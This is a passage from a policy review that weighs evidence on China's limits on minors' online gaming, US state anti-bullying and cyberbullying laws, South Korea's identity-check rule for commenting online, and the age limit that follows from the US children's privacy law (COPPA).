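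In their reply, *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025) widened the analysis to 2,715 pupils with an average age of about 11. Compliance rose to 93.6%, and reported gaming fell by about a quarter, from 60 to 44 minutes a day. But 44 minutes a day is about five hours a week, well over the legal limit of three. Either many pupils broke the rule without being counted as violators, or their reported time included offline games, which Zhou and colleagues say is possible. The survey also had no comparison group, and pupils had to recall how much they had played before the rule.

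The study by Yang and colleagues has a similar weakness. It followed 459 rural adolescents for a year from September 2021, when the rule had already begun. Weekly phone gaming fell from 3.5 to 2.6 hours among those who scored as addicted to their smartphones at the start, and from 2.7 to 2.4 hours among the rest. The addicted group's average addiction score fell from 41 to 30, below the cutoff for addiction, while the other group's went from 20 to 21. Yang and colleagues credit the policy with the fall in play. However, people chosen for high scores tend to score lower the next time even if nothing has changed, because some of them were having an unusually bad month when they first answered.

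Wang's study is stronger because it has a comparison group. It uses a national household survey from 2020 and 2022 to compare high school students under 18 with those aged 18 or 19, who had no limits on play. Relative to the older students, minors cut their time online by 56 minutes a day, about a fifth. The share who played any online games fell by 11 percentage points and the share who played daily by 8 points, though the evidence for the second figure is weaker.

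Most of the 56 minutes comes from the older students, whose time online rose from about 272 to 328 minutes a day. The minors' time fell only from about 256 to 237 minutes. The estimate is therefore right only if minors would also have spent much more time online without the rule. That is plausible, since the 2022 survey took place during the pandemic, but it is hard to check because the survey changed its questions on internet use in 2020 and had not asked about online gaming before then.

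Even in 2022, 19% of the minors said they played daily, though the rule allowed play on only three days in an ordinary week. Wang's working paper described compliance as high, while the abstract of the published version calls it "substantial but incomplete". The rule had a larger effect on students from households of up to four people than on those from larger households, where Wang found no clear effect. One possible reason is that children in larger households have more adults whose identity they can borrow.

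### Why the findings differ

| Study | Rule tested | Source of data | Players covered | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zendle and colleagues | Mainly 2019 | Automatic records from Unity games | All ages, not separated | Other countries |
| Zhou and colleagues (2025) | 2021 | Pupils' own reports | Mostly primary and middle school pupils | None |
| Yang and colleagues | 2021 | Adolescents' own reports | Rural adolescents | None |
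| Wang | 2021 | Students' own reports | High school students aged 16 to 19 | Students aged 18 and 19 |

The studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Most children could comply with the 2019 rule without changing anything, whereas the 2021 rule cut the weekly allowance by more than two thirds. A drop in minors' play would barely show in data that consist mostly of adults' play. Minors may well have played less after 2021, especially the games of large companies, while heavy play in the whole population did not fall.

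The studies are also biased in different directions. Self-reports probably overstate compliance, especially in the study by Zhou's team, which recruited pupils through their teachers. The Unity records don't have this problem, but they understate any effect on minors because they also include adults.

Company figures also count children who play on adults' accounts as adults. This weakens Tencent's report that minors' share of playing time on its games fell after the 2021 rule. The same problem affects the official 2022 industry report, which The China Project attributed to a government-run body. The report put the share of young players who played for less than three hours a week at more than 75%. Wang notes that the figure had been 68% a year earlier, so the improvement was about 8 percentage points, and about a quarter of young players were still over the limit.

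Researchers do not know how many minors evade the rule. In the larger analysis by Zhou's team, only 6% of pupils did. Wang cites reports that about a third of minors used their parents' accounts, and the Cato Institute's *Video Games*, which is critical of the rules, cites a survey in which 77% had registered for games with someone else's identity. These figures differ partly because they answer different questions. The 77% would include a child who once borrowed a parent's identity but rarely plays. The true rate is probably well above 6%, but the rule could reduce play even if many minors evade it, since a child with a borrowed account has to hide it or get a parent to agree.

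### Less gaming without better grades or health

The stated aims of the 2021 notice were to protect minors' physical and mental health and prevent addiction, and many parents also hoped for better schoolwork. Wang tested several of these benefits and found no clear improvement in any. Minors did not study more, exercise more, rank higher in their class or rate their health better than the comparison predicted. They reported sleeping about 15 minutes less a night in 2022 than in 2020, while older students' sleep barely changed, but that difference could be due to chance once Wang accounts for the number of outcomes tested.

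However, the minors' ratings of their happiness, life satisfaction and enjoyment fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to those of the older students. Wang treats this as only suggestive because the sample was small. If the decline is real, the rule harmed some aspects of the mental health it was meant to protect.

The survey cannot rule out small benefits, because it has fewer than a thousand high school students in each wave and they reported their own class rank on a five-point scale. Wang therefore also looked at the results of a mock university entrance exam that 19,203 final-year students in Binzhou sat on 17 January 2022. Students who had turned 18 during the autumn could again play without limit, and those with earlier birthdays had more days of unrestricted play before the exam. If unlimited gaming hurts exam results, scores should fall more steeply with age beyond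 18. A regression kink design tests for such a change in slope.

In the simplest version of the analysis, scores fell by 0.16 standard deviations per year of age among 17-year-olds and by 0.44 among students who had just turned 18. The difference of 0.28 a year implies that a student free to play for the whole semester (0.38 of a year) would score about 0.11 standard deviations lower, so the limit would have a modest but worthwhile benefit. Most estimates from Wang's more careful methods were in the same direction, but they varied widely and were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

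The results may have been disappointing partly because children spent the time on something else. In the December 2021 survey by Zhou's team, 59% of heavy players said they watched short videos when a game locked them out, and 36% said they played sports. These answers don't show whether they did either more than before. Wang, in *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, used estimated downloads and revenue for iPhone apps and found that after the 2021 rule, use of games and education apps fell while use of social media and e-books rose. These data have no ages either, and they compare games with other apps. If children moved from games to the other apps, the comparison counts the move twice, as a loss for games and as a gain for the apps they are compared with.

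In the household survey, by contrast, Wang found that short-video use did not increase and minors' total time online fell. If that is right, switching to other apps cannot be the whole explanation. Another possibility is that gaming was not holding most of these students back, since they already studied for about eight and a half hours a day and had little room for more. The claimed harm was to addicted children, but the rule applied to every minor and the evaluations measured the average student. As in South Korea, a large benefit for a small group would hardly show in that average. Nobody has yet properly measured whether addiction fell in China.

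The Chinese evidence, especially Wang's, supports the conclusion that a government can reduce gaming among minors, though not among all of them, by checking identities and punishing companies. Whether this brings the promised benefits depends on how gaming affects children and what they would do instead. Wang's data cover only the first year. Children who were six or seven in 2021 may never develop the habit that the rule was meant to break, but no study has followed them.

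## Laws against bullying and online abuse in US states and South Korea

US state laws against bullying made schools responsible, which already knew the children involved, whereas China and South Korea had made game companies police their own customers. To curb online abuse, South Korea required large websites to check the identity of everyone who posted a comment. Economists have evaluated the US laws many times, mostly with the same survey, and their results conflict. There is less evidence on the Korean rule, but how it ended is clearer.

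### What the American laws require

Georgia passed the first state anti-bullying law in 1999, shortly after two students killed 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado. Other states followed, and Montana was the last, in April 2015. The laws rarely punish bullies directly. *Anti-Bullying Laws and Youth Risky Health Behaviors* (Muratori and Sabia, 2020) describes a typical law as one that orders school districts to adopt a policy that defines bullying, sets out how staff should investigate it and sets penalties for it. Schools often also have to keep written records of incidents and train teachers and parents to recognise them.

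The US Department of Education scored state anti-bullying laws for breadth and strictness on a scale from 0 to 32. *Do Anti-Bullying Laws Reduce Youth Violence?* (Sabia and Bass, 2015) reports that Washington State scored 30 and Minnesota 3. The scores reflect only the wording of each law, so a state could score highly even if its schools ignored the rules.

Most of the early laws concerned behaviour at school. In 2006 South Carolina became the first state to extend its law to electronic bullying. By 2022, 48 states had provisions on cyberbullying, according to *The impact of online toxicity on the school ecosystem* (Marshall, Klein and colleagues, 2026). Many of these provisions do not cover messages that pupils send from home. In Georgia, schools could rarely punish pupils for such messages until a 2015 law allowed it, according to *Heterogeneous impact of anti-bullying laws on school bullying*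 (Ahmadiani, Valizadeh and colleagues, 2025). *Youth Response to State Cyberbullying Laws* (Dasgupta, 2016) counted only 15 states whose laws covered off-campus behaviour and 18 that had made cyberbullying a crime.

Economists expect laws against bullying to deter bullies because victims report more, schools investigate more and penalties are harsher. They also expect some bullying to move elsewhere, because a pupil who fears punishment at school can bully someone on the way home or online.

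### What legislators knew

Legislators had good evidence that bullying was common. In 2011, 28% of Americans aged 12 to 18 said they had been bullied, according to Sabia and Bass. The evidence that bullying leads to suicide came mostly from surveys. *Associations between Cyberbullying and School Bullying Victimization and Suicidal Ideation*, a typical Canadian survey, found that pupils who reported being bullied at school had about 3.5 times the odds of suicidal thoughts and 1.6 times the odds of a suicide attempt. The figures for online bullying were similar. The claim that bullying leads to suicide got much of its political force from news reports about particular teenagers, such as Megan Meier, who died in 2006 at the age of 13.

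The surveys do not show how much of this harm the bullying caused. Muratori and Sabia point out that bullies may pick on children who are already vulnerable or have few friends, and who might have had more suicidal thoughts even without being bullied. Following children over time helps a little with this problem. *Cyberbullying, mental health, and substance use experimentation among early adolescents* found that victims of online bullying had slightly more symptoms of depression a year later, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The link with suicidal behaviour was much stronger.

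Legislators could look to trials of anti-bullying programmes in schools for evidence of effectiveness. *Anti-Bullying Laws and Weight-Based Disparities in Suicidality* (Churchill, Gyawali and Sabia, 2024) summarises a Dutch trial in which bullying and depression fell in 15 schools that ran a programme, compared with 32 that did not, but the gains disappeared after the programme ended. Finnish researchers later found clearly less bullying in schools that used an anti-bullying programme.

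These trials tested a programme that schools ran, whereas the state laws mostly required districts to write a policy, often without funding to carry it out. A study of Texas schools found more bullying in those with anti-bullying policies, though schools with a serious problem may be more likely to adopt one. When most states passed their laws, nobody had tested whether legally requiring a policy would reduce bullying.

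### Bullying and violence at school

Sabia and Bass made the first broad evaluation of the laws. They ran a difference-in-differences analysis of 1993 to 2013 data from the Youth Risk Behavior Surveys, in which US high school students answer questions about fights, threats and other risks every two years. Their best-known finding is that school violence fell by 7 to 13% and bullying by 8 to 12%.

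The average state law reduced bullying by 3.5 to 4.5% but had no detectable effect on fights at school, threats with weapons or absences because of fear. The estimates were precise enough to rule out improvements in these outcomes larger than 2.5 to 9.3%, depending on the measure. The largest effects on violence came from about five states, including New Jersey and Connecticut, whose laws included the strictest version of at least four of five key requirements. Fights at school fell by 13% in those states, or about 1.6 percentage points from a national average of 12.2%.

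Sabia and Bass found these effects after grouping the laws by overall score, school-policy score, whether the state supplied a model policy, each of the five requirements, and the number of strict requirements. They compared each grouping with four measures of safety. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests on laws that do nothing, there is a 64% chance that at least one result will look statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance is a less likely explanation here because stricter laws generally did better than weaker ones, and because there was little sign of change in outcomes the laws should not affect, such as arrests of people in their early twenties or teenagers' use of bicycle helmets.

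Other results in the paper are harder to believe. Sabia and Bass report that the laws reduced fatal school shootings by teenagers, but their data contain only 135 such shootings in 20 years, so a few shootings could create or erase the effect. They also report that arrests of minors fell by 9 to 11% relative to those of young adults. Arrest records don't depend on what students say in a survey, but the strictest laws reduced fights of all kinds, on and off school property, by less than 4%, so a fall of about 10% in arrests seems too large for a school policy to have caused.

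Muratori and Sabia repeated the bullying analysis with surveys up to 2019. After a state adopted a law, the share of students who reported bullying at school fell by an average of 1.8 to 2.4 percentage points, or 9 to 12%. But the survey had no question about bullying until 2009, and 31 states already had laws by the end of that year, as Churchill and colleagues note. Those states have no earlier answers to compare, so they contribute almost nothing to the estimate, which depends on about 20 states that adopted laws later.

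The other weakness is that bullying may have been falling before the laws took effect. Relative to other states, bullying was already 1.4 to 2.4 points lower in the last survey before a state's law than in earlier surveys. It was about 3 points lower in the survey around adoption and 4 to 4.8 points lower after that. Muratori and Sabia note that the dip before adoption could be due to chance, and conclude that the laws caused the decline. But the figures fit a steady decline that began before the laws about as well as they fit laws that work slowly.

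Bias from states adopting laws at different times is less of a concern. Muratori and Sabia used the older single-regression method to estimate the effect on bullying, but its error usually understates a law's benefits, so it is unlikely to have produced a false reduction in bullying.

Self-reporting could also hide a real reduction, because a law that teaches pupils what counts as bullying may lead more of them to say they were bullied. *Evaluation of Iowa's anti-bullying law* (Ramirez, Ten Eyck and colleagues, 2016) analysed surveys of 253,000 pupils in the state, where the law took effect in 2007. The odds of being left out or the target of rumours were 24% higher in 2008 than in 2005, and still 8% higher in 2010. The researchers suspect that the law made pupils more aware of bullying. But they had no comparison state, and the survey moved from paper to the internet between 2005 and 2008,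 which could have changed the answers by itself.

Studies of a single state can overstate a law's effect. Ahmadiani and colleagues estimate that Georgia's 2015 law reduced the share of bullied students by 10 to 20 percentage points. But the share who reported being bullied was about 16% in the years before the state tightened its rules in 2010 and 20% in the two school years after the 2015 law took effect, so the estimated reduction depends on how the statistical model adjusts for other changes. Georgia also changed its survey question twice. It first asked students how many days they had been bullied, then whether they agreed that they had been bullied, and then how often it had happened.

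### Suicide and risky behaviour

States passed these laws largely to prevent suicide, which researchers can measure without relying on self-reports. *Anti‐Bullying Laws and Suicidal Behaviors Among Teenagers* (Rees, Sabia and Kumpas, 2022) found that the suicide rate of girls aged 14 to 18 fell by 13 to 16% after a state adopted a law. An earlier version, *The Effect of Anti-Bullying Laws on Youth Suicides* (Kumpas, Rees and Sabia, 2019), used death certificates from 1993 to 2017 and estimated a fall of 8 to 12%, or 0.34 to 0.47 deaths per 100,000 girls. Among the roughly ten million American girls of that age, this would mean about 35 to 47 fewer deaths a year. Suicides did not fall significantly among women aged 19 to 23, whom the laws did not cover, and neither did teenagers' deaths from other causes. The researchers found little evidence of an effect on boys.

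Such a small fall in bullying seems unlikely to prevent so many suicides. If a law cut the share of girls who are bullied from 20% to 18%, and bullied girls were 3.5 times as likely as other girls to die by suicide, suicides among girls would fall by about 3%. With the risk for other girls set at 1, the average risk would fall from 0.80 + 0.20 × 3.5 = 1.50 to 0.82 + 0.18 × 3.5 = 1.45. Even if every girl who died by suicide had been bullied, suicides would fall by only 10%.

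The larger estimate could still be right. The laws may have mainly protected the girls at highest risk, or led teachers to notice distressed pupils who weren't being bullied. Rees and colleagues found that bullying fell most among girls and among teenagers who identified as lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning. But part of the estimate may be noise, especially as it grew by several points between the two versions, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

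Churchill and colleagues studied overweight and obese teenagers, whom bullies often target, using surveys from 1991 to 2017. Their main results also held with one of the newer estimators designed for laws that took effect at different times in different places.

| Reported in the past year by overweight and obese teenagers | Change after a law, in points | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously considered suicide | −1.1 | −6 |
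| Made a suicide plan | −1.0 | −7 |
| Attempted suicide | −0.8 | −9 |
| Made an attempt that needed medical care | −0.6 | −19 |

They detected no change among teenagers of healthy weight. They also tested the difference between the two groups directly, which is better practice than noting that one result is significant and the other is not, and mostly confirmed it. Bullying at school fell by 1.2 points among the heavier teenagers, so here too the fall in suicidal behaviour looks large relative to the fall in bullying.

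Researchers have searched the same surveys for effects by sex, race, sexual orientation and weight, and testing more groups makes chance findings more likely. Some results have already failed to replicate. Rees and colleagues found some of their largest effects among sexual minority students, but *Affirm My Identity, Save My Life*, a review of suicide prevention in schools, describes a study of 22 states that found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts or attempts in this group from 2005 to 2015.

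In *The impact of anti-bullying laws on children's social-behavioral skills*, Sun and Zhao (2025) found no overall effect on five teacher ratings of younger children's behaviour. They did find gains on two of the ratings among poor children and on one among Hispanic children. But testing five ratings on all the children and on six subgroups (by poverty, ethnicity and sex) makes 35 tests, and three gains are only slightly more than the one or two that should look significant by chance.

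The most reliable finding is that the laws did little to reduce risky behaviour. Earlier surveys had linked bullying to drinking, smoking, drug use and unsafe sex, and public health bodies used this to argue for action. Muratori and Sabia analysed survey answers from about 1.5 million students between 1997 and 2019 and found no significant change in any of these behaviours for the average student. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 1.7 percentage points in binge drinking, which 22.6% of students reported. The result held with a newer estimator and in a separate household survey. They also found signs that drugs became less common on school property although drug use did not fall, which suggests that drug activity moved elsewhere.

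Binge drinking did fall by an estimated 7.2 points among sexual minority students, but this is one result among many subgroups and needs confirmation. For other students, either bullying does not cause most of the drinking and smoking associated with it, or the laws prevented only milder bullying. Either way, a survey that links bullying to a harm is a poor guide to how much of that harm a law will prevent.

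Stricter laws also cost more. Minnesota's budget office estimated that strict reporting rules and staff training would cost school districts about $20 million a year. Sabia and Bass put the benefits from reduced crime at about $22 million a year for the average state, a figure that relies on their large estimate of the effect on arrests. The benefits would be much greater if the laws prevent even a few suicides, but otherwise a strict law could easily cost more than it saves.

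### Provisions on cyberbullying

Almost all of this evidence concerns bullying at school, although many of the later laws were meant to reduce online abuse. Evaluations of the cyberbullying provisions by Dasgupta, by Muratori and Sabia, and by Baidoo, Alvarez and Hawkins (*The Impact of Cyberbullying Laws on Student Cyberbullying By Sexual Minority Status*, 2026) all used the Youth Risk Behavior Surveys but reached three different conclusions.

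| Study | Survey years | Main outcome | After a cyberbullying law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta | 2001–2013 | Threats, fear and bullying at school | 11 to 17% more students reported them |
| Muratori and Sabia | 2011–2019 | Cyberbullying | No detectable change |
| Baidoo and colleagues | 2011–2021 | Cyberbullying | 1 to 2 points fewer students reported it |

The surveys did not ask about electronic bullying until 2011, by which time most states had already extended their laws to cover it. Dasgupta therefore used violence and bullying at school as a substitute. After a state passed a cyberbullying law, more students said they had felt unsafe or been threatened with a weapon. Dasgupta suggests that the laws may have made victims more willing to report, and adds that students also reported better grades and no more sadness or suicidal thoughts. But the same figures would appear if the laws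 had backfired. As with Iowa, only a measure that does not depend on students' willingness to report could settle the question.

Baidoo and colleagues measured cyberbullying itself, using answers from 911,086 students in 44 states. By 2021, 17 of those states had laws that only mention cyberbullying, 25 had laws that also cover off-campus behaviour, and two had neither. The share of students who reported cyberbullying was about 1 percentage point lower under the narrower laws and 2 points lower under the broader ones, compared with about 15% of students overall. Both confidence intervals reach almost to zero.

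The broader laws reduced cyberbullying by 10 points among sexual minority students, with a confidence interval from 6 to 15, and had no effect on other students. If about 15% of students belonged to the group, these results would lower the average by 1.5 points. The effect on sexual minority students is far larger than any found for anti-bullying laws in general. Off-campus provisions could plausibly matter most, since much online abuse happens outside school. But only two states had neither provision by 2021, which leaves few states for comparison in the later years. Sexual identity was also a new question in many states, so the mix of students who answered it changed. The 10-point result should be replicated in other data before anyone relies on it.

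In *Does cyberbullying impact youth suicidal behaviors?*, Nikolaou (2017) used differences in state laws to estimate the effect of cyberbullying itself. Bullies may choose victims who are already at risk, so Nikolaou used the laws to isolate the part of cyberbullying that had nothing to do with the victim. Nikolaou estimated that cyberbullying raised the share of students with suicidal thoughts by 14.5 percentage points and the share who attempted suicide by 8.7 percentage points.

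This method works only if the laws reduced cyberbullying by a known amount and affected suicide in no other way. If suicidal thoughts fall by 0.3 percentage points after a law and cyberbullying falls by 2 points, the implied effect of cyberbullying is 0.3 ÷ 0.02 = 15 points. If cyberbullying really fell by only half a point, the estimate becomes 60 points, and if it did not fall at all, the calculation is meaningless. Nikolaou reports that the laws did limit cyberbullying, but Muratori and Sabia could not detect a reduction. Muratori and Sabia also object that the laws may have made teachers and parents watch children more closely, which could prevent suicides without any change in bullying. Nikolaou's figures are therefore weak evidence about the harm cyberbullying does and of little use for judging how well the laws work.

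Together, these studies suggest a small fall in bullying at school, probably larger under strict laws, but the effect on cyberbullying is unsettled. Marshall and colleagues likewise describe the effects of cyberbullying provisions as small and say few evaluations exist.

### Laws that punish online speech

Some lawmakers went further and penalised the messages themselves. Dasgupta reports that states that made cyberbullying a crime set fines of $50 to $2,500 and jail terms usually of three months to a year. These laws can conflict with freedom of speech, and courts struck down two well-known examples.

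Albany County, New York, made cyberbullying a crime in 2010. The county used the law to prosecute a 16-year-old student who had anonymously posted photographs of classmates on Facebook with sexual comments about them. In *People v. Marquan M.* (2014), New York's highest court struck the law down by five votes to two. The court agreed that the government may protect children from cyberbullying, but found that this law covered far more. It applied to messages about adults as well as children, and to almost any electronic communication meant to annoy or embarrass someone, even a telephone call. The county asked the court to read the law as a ban on only a few kinds of sexual or private material, but the court refused because that would have meant rewriting it.

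The Canadian province of Nova Scotia passed its Cyber-safety Act in 2013, weeks after the death of Rehtaeh Parsons, a 17-year-old whose classmates had circulated a photograph of her alleged rape. Victims could ask for a protection order against a bully, and an official could grant it before the accused had heard about the case. The Act defined cyberbullying so broadly that it could include any electronic message likely to cause distress or harm someone's reputation. In *Crouch v. Snell* (2015), a dispute between two former business partners, Justice Glen McDougall of the province's Supreme Court called the Act a "colossal failure" and struck down all of it for violating freedom of expression and the right to fair procedure. Nova Scotia later replaced it with a narrower law.

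Both laws began with harm to teenagers and ended up covering quarrels between adults. As with California's law on violent games, the courts' decisions make it impossible to measure what the laws would have achieved. Laws that put duties on schools have lasted better, partly because schools already have some power to discipline pupils for what they say. But in 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that a Pennsylvania school had wrongly punished a cheerleader for a vulgar Snapchat post sent outside school. It added that schools may still act against serious bullying of particular people.

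### South Korea's identity checks

South Korea's government saw anonymity as the cause of online abuse. Several cases had shocked the public in the mid-2000s, including one in which internet users identified and hounded a woman who had not cleaned up after her dog on the Seoul subway. From July 2007, portals with more than 300,000 daily visitors, and somewhat smaller news sites, had to verify users' identities before letting them post. After the actress Choi Jin-sil died by suicide in 2008, following malicious online rumours, the government extended the rule to sites with more than 100,000 daily visitors.

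A site usually checked a user's name against their resident registration number, a 13-digit number every citizen receives for life. Users could still hide their identity from other readers by posting under a nickname, but the site could identify them if the police or a victim took legal action.

In the government's own counts, abusive comments fell from 15.8% of the total before the rule to 13.9% shortly afterwards, and by a further 0.9 points in 2008. The counts had no comparison group, and people had to judge which comments were abusive, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. Even if the rule caused the whole initial fall, about seven in eight abusive comments remained, and their writers had all proved who they were. Anonymity towards the website was therefore clearly not the main reason for the abuse. Anonymity towards other readers, which the rule still allowed, might have been.

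The rule could also work only where companies complied with it. In 2009 Google turned off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube so that it would not have to check users' identities. Korean users could still upload and comment by choosing another country in their settings.

In July 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million accounts at Nate, a web portal, and Cyworld, a social network, both run by SK Communications. South Korea had about 50 million people at the time. The stolen data included names, telephone numbers and email addresses, along with encrypted passwords and resident registration numbers. Koreans could rarely change their registration numbers, which banks and government offices also used to identify them.

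Critics blamed the identity rule for the breach, and they were partly right. The rule forced large sites to verify their users and to keep the verification data until six months after a post came down. This added to the damage by making the sites' collections of personal data larger and giving companies a legal reason to keep them. But SK Communications would probably have held much of the stolen data without the rule. Korean websites had collected registration numbers long before 2007, often as a condition of opening an account, and Cyworld had built its network on real names. In 2008 hackers had also stolen the data of more than ten million customers of Auction, an online marketplace that had its own commercial reasons to know who its customers were.

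On 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down. It accepted the aim of reducing abuse but found no evidence that illegal posts had fallen significantly, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites. It weighed this uncertain benefit against the loss of anonymous speech, the burden on website operators and the risk that stored identity data would leak. Victims already had other remedies, such as asking a site to remove a post or suing its author, and investigators could often trace people through their internet addresses. The judges treated the rule's poor results as a legal reason to end it. Two years later the same court upheld the midnight gaming curfew, when the first survey evidence on its effects had only begun to appear.

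### A duty on schools or a check on everyone

The American school laws and the Korean identity rule may have reduced the behaviour they targeted by similar amounts. The share of abusive comments in South Korea initially fell from 15.8% to 13.9%, a 12% reduction. Muratori and Sabia estimate that the American laws reduced bullying at school by 9 to 12%. Only the American estimate comes from a comparison with other states, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, these figures are not evidence that the Korean rule failed because it was unusually weak.

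The laws differed in who carried the burden. An American school deals with the few pupils in a reported case. Its staff know both sides, can look into the history between them and can call the parents. A mistake by the school affects a handful of people, who can complain. The Korean rule required information from everyone who wanted to comment, most of whom had never abused anybody, and a single theft could expose them all. It also did not require websites to deal with the abuse, so someone still had to report a comment and pursue its author.

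Schools can do little about abuse from strangers or between adults, however, and their power over pupils outside school is uncertain. Identity checks look most attractive for abuse that schools cannot easily reach, and lawmakers now require age checks there that often collect identity data too. A narrower alternative is to require websites to respond to reports of abuse, as schools must, without first identifying every user. The American studies and Korean counts do not show how well that would work, because nobody in these cases tried it as a substitute for identity checks.

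## The US children's privacy law (COPPA) and the under-13 age limit

The US Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998 to reduce the personal data that websites hold about children, whereas South Korea's identity rule led them to hold more. The Act requires commercial websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. Most large platforms set their minimum age at 13 because of the Act, although it does not bar younger children from any site.

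### What Congress knew

In March 1998, 40 FTC staff members spent two weeks checking what information commercial websites asked visitors for. *Privacy Online* (Landesberg, Levin and colleagues, 1998) reported that 89% of the 212 children's sites collected personal information from children. Only 23% told children to ask a parent first, and three sites required a parent's consent. One site asked children whether they had received stocks or mutual funds as gifts, and published the full names, ages and home towns of contest winners. The survey may have understated the problem, because the FTC had announced that it would choose the children's sites from Yahooligans!, a web directory for children, which gave their owners time to improve them.

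Parents disliked these practices. In a poll by the privacy researcher Alan Westin, 97% of parents whose children used the internet said that websites should not sell or rent children's information. There was much less evidence that the practices put children in physical danger. In the FTC's testimony to a Senate committee, *Protection of Children's Privacy on the World Wide Web* (1998), its chairman, Robert Pitofsky, warned that sexual predators were finding children through bulletin boards and online services. But he conceded that there was "little evidence directly linking commercial data collection to these problems".

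The evidence of harm was therefore strong for the loss of privacy itself but weak for abuse by strangers. Nobody had tested whether the law would work. The survey showed that sites rarely asked parents, but not how many would start asking if the law required it, or what the others would do instead.

The age limit came partly from the FTC, which recommended in June 1998 that sites get parental consent for children aged 12 and under. For older children, it recommended only that sites tell parents and let them remove the data. Congress adopted the consent rule and dropped the rule for older children. *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011) reports that earlier drafts of the bill used other ages and that public-interest groups pressed for 13, but it could not establish exactly how the choice was made. One reason may have been that, as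 FTC chairman Robert Pitofsky testified, citing a magazine report, most children's sites aimed at 8- to 11-year-olds, while teenagers visited the same sites as adults.

### Why general sites chose a ban

COPPA covers sites directed at children under 13, and other sites only if they have "actual knowledge" that they are collecting a child's data. Sites must let parents review and delete their child's data. Parents can give consent by telephone, post or credit card, or by email combined with a password. The FTC accepted a simpler method from sites that used the data only internally.

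A general site that asks for a birthdate and admits someone who enters an age of ten knows it has a child user and must get a parent's consent. If it turns away everyone who enters an age under 13, it doesn't have that knowledge, even if many of its users lied. Checking parents' consent costs money, and a free service earns little from each child, so most general sites banned under-13s in their terms of service. In 2011 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said the company had its age limit only because of COPPA.

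FTC staff advised sites to ask for users' ages without hinting at the right answer, and to use a cookie to stop rejected children from going back and changing their birthdate. These steps don't stop children who already know which answer to give. In April 2001, The Christian Science Monitor's *A year later, kids' privacy rules still debated* quoted a critic who said that children were "just lying about their age on adult sites". In a later report to Congress, the FTC acknowledged that children might lie about their age on general sites and pointed to age verification technology as a possible supplement.

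### Parents who helped their children sign up

In July 2011, boyd and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14 through an online panel and weighted the sample to match the national population of such parents.

| Child's age | Had a Facebook account | Parent knew at sign-up (of those with an account) | Parent helped (of those who knew) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 95% | 78% |
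| 11 | 32% | 88% | 68% |
| 12 | 55% | 82% | 76% |
| 13 | 69% | 82% | 60% |
| 14 | 78% | 88% | 47% |

About 38% of the 10- to 12-year-olds had an account, and roughly three in five of those had signed up with a parent's help. The 38% is probably too low, since parents could not report accounts they did not know about.

Of the parents who had helped an underage child join Facebook, 90% knew it had a minimum age, so ignorance of the rule does not explain why they helped. But among parents who knew of a minimum age, fewer than half knew that it was 13, and 35% thought it was only a recommendation. When asked why the limit existed, many parents mentioned maturity, adult content or sexual predators, and only two mentioned privacy. The survey could not show whether parents saw the limit as closer to a legal drinking age or to a film rating, which is only guidance. About 78% said they would in some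 circumstances let their child join a service before reaching its minimum age, most often for school.

Among parents, 89% thought Facebook should have an age limit, and on average they suggested almost 15. But 93% wanted the final say over their own child. COPPA was meant to give parents this choice. Companies banned under-13s instead, so parents had to either keep their child off the site or help the child lie about their age.

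### What a false age does

If a child gives a false birthdate, the site does not have to notify the parents, ask for their consent or let them delete the data. A ten-year-old who claims to be 13 will also be recorded as 18 at the age of 15, so any protection that depends on the recorded age, such as a limit on messages from adults, will end three years early. A ten-year-old who claims to be 18 never gets that protection. Australia's minimum age for social media accounts faces the same problem wherever platforms rely on the birthdates they already hold.

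In 2011, one of Facebook's advisers said the company removed 20,000 underage users a day, or about 7 million a year. The same year, Consumer Reports estimated that 7.5 million children under 13 had used the site, so the removals were not keeping up.

boyd and colleagues conclude that COPPA undermined its own aims, but their survey has no counterfactual. Without the law, Facebook might have admitted ten-year-olds openly and collected the same data without asking their parents. For children who lied, the main loss was probably the correct age on their account, which would have allowed the site to treat them as children. The ban also probably kept some children away. boyd and colleagues cite a European survey which found that more under-13s generally used social networks in countries where the leading network had no age limit. That comparison is rough, since the countries differ in other ways,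 but it suggests that even a limit that is easy to evade has some effect.

### Children's sites and early enforcement

COPPA seems to have worked better on sites made for children, which could not escape the law by banning their audience. A year after the rules took effect, the Center for Media Education, a campaign group, found that many children's sites had cut the data they collected. But only 19 of the 50 sites it found collecting information from young children complied with the parental notice and consent rules, according to Youth Today's *News Briefs* (2001). In April 2001 the FTC checked 144 children's sites and found progress since 1998, according to InternetNews' *Etch-A-Sketch Maker Draws FTC's Ire*. It still sent warning letters to more than 50 operators, over a third of the sites it had checked (FTC, 2002).

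None of these surveys had a comparison group, and some of the progress would have happened anyway. The share of general commercial sites that gave any notice of how they used personal data rose from 14% in 1998 to 88% in 2000, although no federal law required it. Better privacy notices on children's sites are therefore weak evidence that COPPA worked. The fall in data collection on children's sites is more convincing, because the share of general sites that collected personal information rose from 92% to 97% over the same two years.

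Some companies that served children, such as Neopets and Club Penguin, limited what users could do or built systems for getting parents' consent, often by credit card. Other companies had little reason to fear the FTC, which had brought only 12 cases by early 2007. Fines totaled $1.8 million, more than half of it from the social network Xanga, according to The Register (2007). The FTC still judged the law "effective".

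Unusually, Congress wrote into the Act a requirement that the FTC later review the law's effects on data collection, children's access to information and the number of sites for children. But the FTC relied heavily on public comments. It received five comments on false ages, and the two that described children lying gave no figures.

### The YouTube settlement

In 2013 the FTC widened its definition of personal information to include persistent identifiers, the codes in cookies and devices that let companies recognise the same user over time. Personalised advertising depends on these identifiers, so a free service for children could no longer run it without parents' consent.

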